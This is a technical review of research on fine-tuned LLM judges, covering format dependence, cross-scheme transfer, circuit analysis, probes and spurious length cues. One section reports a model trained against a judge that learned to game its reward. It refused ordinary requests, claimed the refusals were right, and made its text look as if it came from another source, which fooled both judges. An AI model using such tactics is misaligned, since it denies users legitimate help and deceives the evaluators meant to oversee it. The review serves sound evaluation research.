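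The evaluators always received the question, response A and response B in the same template and returned "A" or "B" in a fixed format. The study therefore provides no evidence on how they would perform with another template or evaluation scheme.

### Evaluators used as training signals

Developers can cause a change of content by using an evaluator's scores as rewards to train another model with reinforcement learning. That model soon differs from those in the evaluator's training data. It is a harsher test than a newly released model because, if a score is the true quality plus an error, training for high scores favours responses that the evaluator overrates.

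In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied reference scores from 0 to 9 for training the evaluators and later for checking the models trained against those evaluators. On a fixed test set, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with the reference scores from 0.42 to 0.88 (Krippendorff's alpha).

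That agreement did not last once the evaluators were used as training signals. Models trained against evaluators that gave a score without reasoning earned increasingly high scores from them, and most reached the maximum. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger evaluators delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did penalising the models for moving away from their starting point. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter evaluator's alpha to 0.90, but the same failure followed.

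The 4-billion-parameter evaluator that reasoned before scoring had an alpha of 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 of the 14-billion-parameter evaluator without reasoning, but models trained against the smaller one earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well as from the evaluator itself. Agreement on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to which evaluator would work better as a training signal. This advantage depended on learning from the reference model's reasoning, since reasoning evaluators trained by reinforcement learning alone failed in the same way as those that did not reason.

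However, responses with high reference scores were not necessarily good. Liu and colleagues read one such model's responses and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and then state that its refusal was right. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of responses under a different prompt. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

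The evaluator's template stayed the same during training, so this is a change of content. But part of the tactic was to make the response look finished and the text after it look like it came from somewhere else. This is possible because the evaluator receives everything as one string. Liu and colleagues rewrote the evaluation prompt several times to add rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

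## Evaluators used under a scheme they were not trained on

Singh and colleagues changed the questions and responses but kept the prompt template the same. Changing the evaluation scheme is a harder test, because an evaluator trained only to compare two responses must now score a single response, or the reverse. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this on four released evaluators in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* and concluded that fine-tuning had turned them into classifiers that work only on their training task. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, but every model in it dates from 2023 or earlier.

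### Four evaluators on one another's test sets

The four evaluators were JudgeLM-7B, PandaLM-7B, Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-13B. JudgeLM was trained to score two responses side by side, PandaLM to pick the better of two, Prometheus to score one response against a rubric, and Auto-J both to compare and to score. Huang and colleagues ran each evaluator on the others' test sets, keeping the evaluator's own template where it fitted the task and otherwise changing it as little as they could. To make JudgeLM score one response, they removed the second answer and asked for one score instead of two. To make Prometheus compare responses, they added a second one and asked for two scores.

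The first three tests in the table are pairwise, and their columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference. The Prometheus test is pointwise, and its column shows Pearson correlations for the part of the test closest to Prometheus's training data.

| Evaluator | Trained to | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
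| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Compare and score | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers in one prompt | Score | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, each answer scored separately | Score | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | – | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | – | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

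On its own test, Prometheus agreed with the reference scores more closely than GPT-4 did. On JudgeLM's pairwise test, which allows ties, it was right only 24.58% of the time, while choosing at random among the three verdicts would be right about 33% of the time. The two evaluators trained only to compare were poor at scoring, with correlations of about 0.4.

Prometheus did much better when it scored each answer in a separate prompt and software picked the higher score. The questions, responses and reference verdicts were the same, so the rise from 24.58% to 54.24% is an effect of format alone. Changing the format closed about half of the gap to JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test and more than four-fifths of the gap to Auto-J on Auto-J's. On Auto-J's test, Prometheus also did better than JudgeLM and PandaLM, both of which were trained to compare answers. Much of its failure therefore came from having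 to judge two answers in one prompt, not from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones. The 54.24% may still understate how well its scores separate good answers from bad, because a five-point scale produces many equal scores, and each one counts as a mistake unless the reference is also a tie. The paper does not report how many verdicts were ties or unreadable.

Each pairwise evaluator kept its own template on the others' tests, so these results mainly measure the effect of a change in content. JudgeLM scored 68.17% on PandaLM's test, less than a point below PandaLM, and Auto-J scored higher than both. PandaLM transferred less well, scoring 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, while the reference verdicts in JudgeLM's test came from GPT-4, so the standard of judgement changed along with the content.

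Auto-J held up best. It came within seven points of GPT-4 on all three pairwise tests and reached a correlation of 0.614 on the pointwise one. Training on both schemes may be the reason, but Auto-J also had a different base model and nearly twice as many parameters as JudgeLM and PandaLM. The study did not include a version of Auto-J trained on only one scheme.

### Conversations, single aspects and extra instructions

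All four evaluators were trained on single-turn exchanges. On the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, their accuracy ranged from 48.7% for JudgeLM to 55.2% for PandaLM, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to single-turn evaluation, but the questions and responses were also new, so the test does not isolate the effect of the extra turn. PandaLM trailed GPT-4 by 11.7 points on MT-Bench and by 17.8 points on JudgeLM's single-turn test. JudgeLM showed the opposite pattern, trailing GPT-4 by 18.2 points on MT-Bench and by 7.6 on PandaLM's single-turn test. Prometheus also had a faulty prompt, which mentioned a reference answer that the template did not contain.

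The researchers then asked for verdicts on a single aspect of quality for each benchmark: factual accuracy on the three parts of HaluEval, toxicity on ToxicChat and safety on SALAD-Bench. They compared prompts that named the aspect with each evaluator's ordinary prompt. Naming the aspect changes the rubric, and therefore the content of the prompt. The figures are percentage accuracy.

| Test | Auto-J, ordinary prompt | Auto-J, aspect prompt | Prometheus-7B, ordinary prompt | Prometheus-7B, aspect prompt | GPT-4, aspect prompt |
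|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 59.60 | 58.30 | 48.90 | 47.90 | 72.50 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.47 | 53.10 | 46.60 | 44.50 | 72.00 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.50 | 63.10 | 53.40 | 51.00 | 84.50 |
| ToxicChat | 87.70 | 87.40 | 81.20 | 77.10 | 94.50 |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.77 | 86.88 | – | – | 98.75 |

On the first four tests, naming the aspect made little difference to Auto-J and lowered Prometheus's accuracy by one to four points. Huang and colleagues conclude that both evaluators had lost the general ability to understand instructions. This is surprising for Prometheus, whose training data contained thousands of different rubrics.

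But Auto-J gained 15 points from the safety prompt on SALAD-Bench, which the conclusion does not explain. For HaluEval and ToxicChat, the researchers added only a few words to Auto-J's prompt, such as "about factuality". The SALAD-Bench prompt described in some detail what makes a response unsafe. It also removed the option of a tie, which could raise accuracy without any understanding of safety. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only with the aspect prompts, so the results don't show how much the same changes would help a model that follows such prompts.

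Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.39% to 68.57% on its own test and from 68.17% to 41.14% on PandaLM's. PandaLM's accuracy hardly changed. Among the closed models, GPT-4 fell from 75.78% to 64.86% on PandaLM's test, while GPT-3.5 gained six points there and lost three on JudgeLM's. The harm from examples was therefore not limited to fine-tuned evaluators, although the paper contrasts them with the closed models, which it describes as improving greatly with examples.

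The models differed more clearly when the prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict. GPT-3.5 gained 2.7 points on one test and 5.6 on the other. Training had fixed the output format of JudgeLM and PandaLM so firmly that they kept to it despite the instruction. The reworded prompt did almost no harm to their verdicts, with accuracy changing by less than a point.

### The argument that fine-tuning leaves a classifier

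From these results and one further experiment, Huang and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Fine-tuned evaluators come close to GPT-4, or surpass it, on test sets built like their training data.
2. They do much worse under other schemes, and they disregard instructions about what to assess or how to answer.
3. Classifiers trained on the same data are about as accurate on those test sets, although they cannot write a rationale.
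4. The classifiers and a fine-tuned evaluator agree with one another much more than they agree with GPT-4.
5. Fine-tuned evaluators are therefore classifiers too, overfitted to one task and one template.

The comparison with classifiers comes from the further experiment, in which the researchers trained three models on each evaluator's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that produced a label or score directly. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of model that encodes text but does not write it, and is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size. The table uses the same measures as the one for the four evaluators.

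| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released evaluator on its own test | 82.39 | 68.97 | 53.6 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7B, written verdict | 82.44 | 72.37 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna-7B, new output layer | 82.16 | 70.87 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa | 81.30 | 72.27 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa was as accurate as Vicuna on every test except Auto-J's, where many prompts probably exceeded DeBERTa's 512-token limit. On PandaLM's test, however, its F1 score was nine points below that of the Vicuna model that generated its verdicts. F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. The lower F1 at equal accuracy suggests that DeBERTa was worse at the rarer verdicts.

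The comparison shows that a model can do well on these test sets without being able to follow instructions, but not that Vicuna lost this ability or that Vicuna and DeBERTa reach their verdicts in the same way. Two models can reach the same answers by different calculations, and the difference may appear only on other material. For example, DeBERTa outscored all four released evaluators on pairs designed to make the worse answer look better.

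The agreement between the three models also has two possible explanations. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, about 0.63 with GPT-4's, and roughly 0.83 to 0.85 with the reference scores. If their departures from the reference were unrelated, their scores would correlate with one another at only about 0.7 (0.83 × 0.85). The models therefore departed from the reference in much the same way, perhaps because all three had picked up the same superficial patterns. Alternatively, each may have learned the predictable part of GPT-4's ratings. The reference scores came from GPT-4, which does not rate the same response identically every time, so three such models would agree more closely with one another than with the reference.

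Showing that evaluators lost abilities also requires measuring those abilities before training, but Huang and colleagues did not test the base models. PandaLM started from LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction tuning, so it had little general instruction-following ability to lose. Before evaluator training, Vicuna-13B usually failed to produce a pair of scores in Zhu and colleagues' test. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that training on complicated evaluation tasks with written reasoning improved a model's general abilities rather than narrowing them.

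The evidence suggests that these evaluators had come to depend on the form of their training prompts and answers, but that part of what they had learned about quality carried over. Prometheus could rank answers when it scored them separately, and JudgeLM could judge PandaLM's pairs. It is unclear whether newer base models become as rigid, since the best small models of 2026 follow output formats reliably before any evaluator training.

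As a remedy, Huang and colleagues also proposed sending GPT-4 the items an evaluator is least confident about. They measured confidence by how concentrated the evaluator's token probabilities were, adjusted for the same measure in its base model. Sending half the items to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.68% to 77.51%, close to GPT-4's own 78.92%. Sending a random half would give about 74.3%, so choosing by confidence accounts for roughly three of the eight points gained. An evaluator's own probabilities can therefore help identify verdicts that are likely to be wrong.

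### A comparison with the untrained model

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, provide the missing comparison with a base model. They trained Qwen3-8B on six yes-or-no criteria, with a separate low-rank adapter for each criterion. They trained one set of adapters on single responses and another on pairs, then used both sets to judge single responses.

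The pointwise and pairwise training data had nearly the same content. For each labelled response, a larger model wrote a second response to the same question that should receive the opposite label. For example, one original response failed the safety criterion because it gave advice on how to pickpocket a stranger, and the new response refused. Another model checked each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it confirmed the intended verdict both times. The pairwise prompt had the same rubric and question as the pointwise prompt and added only the second response.

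The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, as a percentage.

| Criterion | Untrained | Trained on pairs | Trained on single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human or AI-written | 64.0 | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 68.3 | 89.4 |
| Unsafe content | 76.4 | 79.7 | 88.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| Correct tool settings | 71.6 | 70.4 | 88.8 |
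| Correctness | 78.5 | 81.6 | 94.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 75.9 | 87.9 |

Training on pairs slightly improved pointwise judging on average, and only the tool criterion got worse. But the improvement was only about a tenth of that from pointwise training. An evaluator can therefore do badly under a new scheme because its training helped little there, even if the training did not make it worse.

This is partly because, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, ranking two responses correctly does not determine where the boundary between pass and fail lies. An evaluator that is too lenient can put every pair in the right order and still pass bad responses, and training on pairs does not penalize that leniency. An evaluator trained to give scores avoids this problem when used for comparisons, because software can compare the two scores, as it did for Prometheus.

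The study does not report how well the pair-trained adapters judged pairs, so we can't calculate what share of their gain carried over to the other scheme or confirm that they learned the pairwise task well. Each condition also had only one training run, so the average gain of 1.4 points over the untrained model may not be reliable. The 12-point gap between the two kinds of training is much less likely to be due to chance.

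Differences in an evaluator's performance between schemes can also come from the reference ratings. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter chart-reading model, which improved its pairwise judging on every dataset but its pointwise scoring on only one. The paper suggests this is because Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the reference scores for training, while GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B supplied those for testing. The fine-tuned model still ranked responses in broadly the same order as the larger models, even where its scores differed.

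### Specialised evaluators with custom criteria

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, using the researchers' own criteria. One of the five was Prometheus 2, the 7-billion-parameter successor to Prometheus. The other four were safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. The test had 534 items, all labelled by one person, in eight sets of 34 to 113. Six sets covered undesirable output, such as illegal advice or text that could harm a brand, and two covered factual correctness and similarity of meaning. Every verdict was binary.

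All five specialised models had a lower average F1 score than Qwen2.5-7B. Prometheus 2 beat it only on detecting personal information. ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. Granite 3 Guardian did best of the five and beat Qwen2.5-7B on four of the six sets it could judge. The safety classifiers could not judge correctness or similarity.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning restricts flexibility, but their comparison cannot establish this for Prometheus 2, which was built on Mistral-7B and compared with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was the strongest small model in the study. After an earlier round on part of the same data, the researchers had dropped every other general model of up to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, for poor performance. A comparison with Mistral-7B on the full test would show whether evaluator training helped or hurt.

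The prompts also differed. Prometheus 2 gave unexpected results with the custom prompts, so the researchers used its developers' own template. This is a sign of format dependence, and it means the published scores come from the template that suited Prometheus 2 best. The researchers suggest that it did poorly because it had not learned to give two-way verdicts, which is a change in output format, and because it lacked the reference answers it relies on, which is a loss of evidence. For the safety classifiers, the main change was in the criteria, which are part of the content rather than the format.

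### Training on conversations

Huang and colleagues' MT-Bench results raise the question of whether an evaluator for conversations needs training on conversations. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small evaluator on conversations, though for a different purpose. Their benchmark contains pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn, such as contradicting an earlier answer or refusing a question that the document answers. The evaluator must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right.

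The researchers ranked the pairs by how difficult 21 prompted models found them. They then trained three adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, each on 100 pairs. The first adapter's pairs came from the hardest fifth, the second's from the next fifth and the third's from the remaining three-fifths. All three learned to give the answer without reasoning. The researchers tested them on other pairs that people had checked, in the same format as the training pairs, and the software forced every output into a readable form.

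The adapter trained on the easiest pairs scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to wrong or ambiguous labels among the hardest pairs. A human check of 120 randomly chosen pairs supports this explanation, as the 17 marked faulty or ambiguous were concentrated among the hardest. But the groups also differed in the types of flaw they contained. Failing to ask for clarification was the hardest type to identify and accounted for 11 of the 17 problem pairs. The adapter trained on the hardest pairs therefore probably saw fewer of the easier flaws that appeared in the test, as well as more bad labels.

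Another of their tests shows why untrained models are a necessary control. The 21 prompted models also scored each conversation in 100 pairs separately, from 1 to 10. Ranking the models by these scores gave a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with their ranking by direct comparison. On average, the best model scored sound conversations over four points higher than flawed ones, while the weakest three scored them less than one point higher. None of these models was specially trained as an evaluator, so evaluator training can't explain all of the change in performance between schemes.

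The fine-tuning experiment does not show whether training on single exchanges transfers to conversations, because all three adapters were trained and tested on conversations. Testing this would require a fourth adapter trained on single-turn pairs, with the untrained Qwen3.5-4B as the baseline.

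## Where format dependence arises inside the model

Prometheus compared answers badly when both were in one prompt and did much better when it scored each one separately. Either the pairwise prompt disrupted the judgement itself, or a sound judgement was lost on the way to the output. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus and colleagues, May 2026) looks for the cause of a similar inconsistency inside five models. None of the five had evaluator training, so we can only infer that the findings apply to fine-tuned evaluators.

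### Layers, heads and activation patching

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token comes to reflect the words of the response. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token separately. The outputs of these components are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the last token into probabilities for the next token.

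Activation patching tests which components affect a verdict. Researchers run the model on two prompts that receive different verdicts, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measure how much the second verdict changes. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the difference between the two verdicts.

### One circuit for ratings and one for labels

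Feldhus and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B parameters), Llama-3.1 (8B) and Gemma-3 (12B and 27B). The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a review was, and how helpful a response was. Only the last task, which used data from the RewardBench benchmark, resembles an evaluator's ordinary work.

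The researchers built pairs of prompts with the same template and number of tokens but opposite correct answers. For example, one prompt contained a grammatical sentence and the other an ungrammatical one. Any difference in activations within a pair therefore comes from the content. The researchers also put each item into a second template, where the model had to give a label instead of a rating from 1 to 5. For the grammar task, the question became "Is this sentence grammatically acceptable?"

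Patching every connection in turn would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates on the grammar task alone. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each connection from a sending component S to a receiving component R:

score(S → R) = m (S_clean − S_corr) · ∇R

S_clean and S_corr are the sender's activations on the two prompts. The gradient ∇R measures how the expected rating changes with a small change at the receiver. The sign m is +1 or −1, depending on which prompt has the higher expected rating, so that scores from different pairs do not cancel out.

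To check the estimates, they started from the run on the "corrupted" prompt, restored only the k highest-scoring connections to their values from the "clean" prompt, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating E this closed:

recovery = (E_k − E_corr) / (E_clean − E_corr)

If the two prompts have expected ratings of 4.6 and 1.6, and restoring the connections gives 4.3, the recovery is 0.9. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer closed nearly the whole gap, while restoring random connections closed almost none. Five were enough for Gemma-3-27B on RewardBench. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and reviews, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks, where it rose slowly or only partway.

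### The shared-judgement account

The rating circuit and the label circuit for the same task overlap, mostly in the middle and later layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the overlap the "Latent Evaluator" and the parts outside it "Task Formatters". In their account, the shared part computes a judgement on a continuous scale and the format-specific parts turn it into a digit or a label. Inconsistent verdicts then arise mainly in the second step. Their example is a pair of descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake, which Gemma-3-12B rated 3 out of 5 for similarity but labelled "No" when asked whether they were similar. (This is a mild inconsistency, because 3 is the middle of the scale.)

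The shared components might only read the sentence, which both prompts require, so the overlap alone does not show that they judge it. Their positions also do not fit the account neatly. On the grammar task, 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B belonged to the circuits: three to both, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The three shared heads were in the last three layers, while format-specific heads appeared as early as layer 6. In the other four models, the shared part consisted almost entirely of MLPs.

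Two further experiments tested what the shared part does. In the first, the researchers set its outputs to zero and gave the model knowledge tests, then repeated this with an equal number of randomly chosen components. If the shared part is specific to judging, removing it should lower the test scores less than removing random components does. In the second, they copied the shared part's activations from a prompt that had received a high rating into a label prompt that would normally get a negative answer, and counted how often the answer became positive.

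| Model | Clinical knowledge, intact | Shared part removed | Random components removed | Tasks where copying flipped over half the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 0 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 1 of 5 |

Gemma-3-12B is the clear exception in the first experiment, since its shared part evidently also supports factual knowledge. In the other models, removing the shared part did no more harm than removing random components, and usually less, though two of them still lost about 30 points. The random components came from all depths, including the early layers that all later layers depend on, so a control matched for depth would have been fairer. Disrupting the shared connections step by step eventually made judgement collapse.

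Copying the activations worked reliably only in Qwen2.5-7B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures in other models to format-specific parts that do not use the copied activations, especially when the model must choose among three labels. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead represent the judgement differently under each format.

One of their results fits that second reading well. They averaged the difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated items and added it to the shared components during a new prompt. A difference taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the entailment task from 2.75 to 4.94, so the direction carried over between very different subjects. But a difference taken from similarity labels did not reliably raise similarity ratings in any of the five models, and in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered them from 2.86 to 2.08. There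 is therefore good evidence that the two formats use many of the same components, but much weaker evidence outside Qwen2.5-7B that those components hold the same signal under both formats.

The study also does not cover the switch between pointwise and pairwise judging, on which Prometheus failed, because even the RewardBench prompts showed one response at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, patched activations in 41 evaluators and found that they could first change pairwise verdicts a little over halfway through the layers, while the decision on rubric scores for single answers formed in the last tenth. Pairwise and pointwise judging may therefore have less in common internally than a rating and a yes-or-no label do.

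### Reworded instructions and renamed fields

Most of these experiments changed the question and the output format together. Feldhus and colleagues also varied the input wording alone, testing Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on the three tasks about sentences. One version reworded only the instruction. The other also renamed the fields, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", and "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" to "Statement A:" and "Statement B:".

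The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. With 200 connections per circuit, circuits for the reworded instruction overlapped 54–75% with the originals. On the entailment task, Qwen2.5-7B's overlap was 75%, slightly more than the 65–70% between circuits traced on two halves of the same data, so rewording the instruction changed that circuit no more than using different examples did. Renaming the fields lowered the overlap to 42–56%, still far above the 5% or less expected by chance.

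Field names may matter because the model uses them to find the material it has to compare. The second version also rephrased the question, so the names may not account for the whole drop. The comparison does not include how the ratings changed, and a changed circuit may work just as well. Renamed fields are therefore worth testing on trained evaluators, but this comparison does not show that they reduce accuracy.

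### Reading the judgement before it becomes a digit

If a sound judgement is lost near the output, software might recover it by reading the expected rating instead of the written verdict. It might also use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts human ratings from the evaluator's activations. Training a probe leaves the evaluator unchanged but requires rated examples.

Feldhus and colleagues compared these readouts with the most probable digit. The table averages their Spearman correlations with human labels over the five models.

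| Readout | Sentence similarity | Review sentiment | RewardBench responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Expected rating | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The expected rating did better than the most probable digit in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, usually by a small margin. This agrees with *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, where the expected rating did better in 92 of 120 cases. The probe did best on sentence similarity, but it probably overfitted on RewardBench, where it had thousands of activations to fit and only 200 examples. A fourth readout used a single direction in the activations of one head and was trained on the model's own ratings instead of human labels. The researchers recommend it for small preference datasets, but on RewardBench the expected rating did better in four of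 the five models.

The expected rating is therefore a sensible default wherever the digit probabilities are available, and it requires no extra model runs. It is unproven as a remedy for format dependence. All of these correlations come from the rating prompt, so they show that the expected rating recovers detail lost by choosing a single digit, but they don't test whether it makes verdicts agree across formats. The expected rating is also computed from the final probabilities, so it cannot bypass a faulty output stage.

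That limit appeared in Prometheus 2, an evaluator trained to write feedback before its score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version did not follow prompts that asked for an immediate answer, so scoring based on its digit probabilities or its probability of answering "yes" failed entirely. Probes on its activations still recovered useful information about quality.

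However, probes can look better than they are. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B rate the fluency of news summaries. Its rounded expected ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 with expert ratings, while a probe's ratings reached 0.58. But the probe was trained on 1,280 expert-rated summaries, so it had learned how generously the experts scored. The rubric required text without formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, which may have led the model to mark all of them down. Adjusting the model's scores to the experts' scale might have closed part of the gap without using activations.

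Mukherjee and Sitaram tested probes on pairs designed to make the worse answer look better. Across 50 evaluators, average accuracy was 46% with the written verdict and 85% with a probe, or 69% with a probe after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. Probes gave no advantage on two datasets where evaluators scored single answers against a rubric. The researchers also point out that a probe may extract information the evaluator did not use to reach its verdict.

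### Does fine-tuning damage the output or the judgement?

The shared-judgement account suggests that SFT may damage a trained evaluator's output stage for unfamiliar formats but spare its judgement. Older work on fine-tuning makes this plausible. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes a model trained on a task with the answers "True" and "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its outputs on unrelated trivia questions were one of those two words. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthened the circuit a model already used to keep track of objects, instead of replacing it.

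In an example from evaluation, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained every parameter of a 24-billion-parameter model on 3,349 human preferences. The share of readable verdicts rose from 0.3% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, mainly because of a drop on safety questions. Training had mostly taught the model the answer format. They did not tune the training settings, so better settings might have taught it more.

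The rival hypothesis is that SFT ties the judgement itself to the training format, so an evaluator judges less well when the prompt looks different. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) gives this some support, since it found that models formed new circuits when they learned mathematics tasks, mainly by changing the connections between components. The hypothesis also fits changes of input format better, because renamed fields or a moved rubric can affect how the model reads the material, well before it produces a verdict.

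*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines two trained evaluators, Prometheus 2 and Themis, and compares Themis with Llama-3-8B, the model it was trained from. The researchers inserted single errors into summaries and traced how each error lowered the rating. Both Themis and Llama-3-8B passed information about the error to the last token at around layer 13, so SFT had kept the existing route. But SFT changed more than the last step, because it also reduced the direct influence of MLPs in the first 15 layers on the final rating to about a fifth, and the rating became readable at layer 26 instead of 28. The study tested each evaluator with only one prompt template, so it does not show how these mechanisms behave in other formats.

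The results for Prometheus and its successor are compatible with both hypotheses. Prometheus successfully scored answers separately, so it could judge them in its training format, as both hypotheses predict. Probes on Prometheus 2 found information about quality under an unfamiliar prompt, but Mistral-7B might have contained just as much before it was trained as an evaluator. Distinguishing the hypotheses would require comparing the base model with the trained evaluator.

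Researchers could separate the hypotheses by running the fixed-content test on both models and adding probes. For each model, they would fit one probe on activations from the training format and another on activations from the new format, then test both probes on new-format versions of items that neither had seen. They would calculate the gain from training separately for each readout.

| Readout in the new format | If SFT damages the output stage | If SFT ties the judgement to the format |
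|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain disappears |
| Probe fitted on the training format | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
| Probe fitted on the new format | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |

If only the probe fitted on the new format kept the gain, the judgement would have survived in a different internal form. The failure to carry a direction from labels to ratings suggests this might happen. None of these studies ran this experiment on a trained evaluator. The result would affect which fix a developer should choose. A developer could work around a damaged output stage with a probe or by retraining the final layers, but a judgement tied to one format would probably need training examples in others.

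## When the evaluator learns a cue instead of quality

Fine-tuning may have taught the evaluator something easier than judging quality, although both hypotheses about format dependence assume that it learned to judge quality. If most good responses in the training data are long, a model can lower its loss by rating long responses highly, regardless of content. Length is then a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with high or low ratings in the training data but is not what the rating is about. Fluency and authorship can also be spurious cues. In LMCA, for example, the critiques written by models were disproportionately weak. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the rubric, since fluency is a fair basis for rating style but a poor one for rating accuracy.

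### An evaluator that reads only length

Suppose a training set contains 100 good responses, 90 of them long, and 100 bad responses, 90 of them short. One evaluator uses only length and labels every long response good. Another ignores length and classifies quality correctly 85% of the time. The table shows their accuracy on three test sets with equal numbers of good and bad responses.

| Test set | Good responses that are long | Bad responses that are long | Length evaluator | Quality evaluator |
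|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built like the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Length unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Worse responses made longer | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% |

The usual test, on unseen items from the same source, gives the worse evaluator the higher score. Testing on more items from that source would only make the 90% figure more precise.

A real model can use length and content together, but this does not necessarily help. If the two signals make independent errors, the best estimate from the training data is:

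log [P(good) / P(bad)] = ±log(0.9/0.1) ± log(0.85/0.15) = ±2.20 ± 1.73

The first term is positive if the response is long, and the second is positive if its content seems good. For a long response with content that seems bad, the sum is about 0.46, which gives a probability of 0.61 that the response is good. Length always outweighs content, so this model gives the same verdicts as the evaluator that uses only length, even though it has useful information about quality. The same effect may partly explain why Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did so much better than written verdicts on misleading pairs.

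Adding another 200 examples built in the same way would change nothing. But adding 12 counterexamples (short good responses and long bad ones, in equal numbers) would lower the share of examples in which length matches quality from 90% to 84.9%, and the verdicts would then follow content rather than length. Length would still affect the probabilities, and any score based on them, until the developer had added a total of 160 counterexamples. Real fine-tuning is less exact than this, so the numbers only illustrate the principle.

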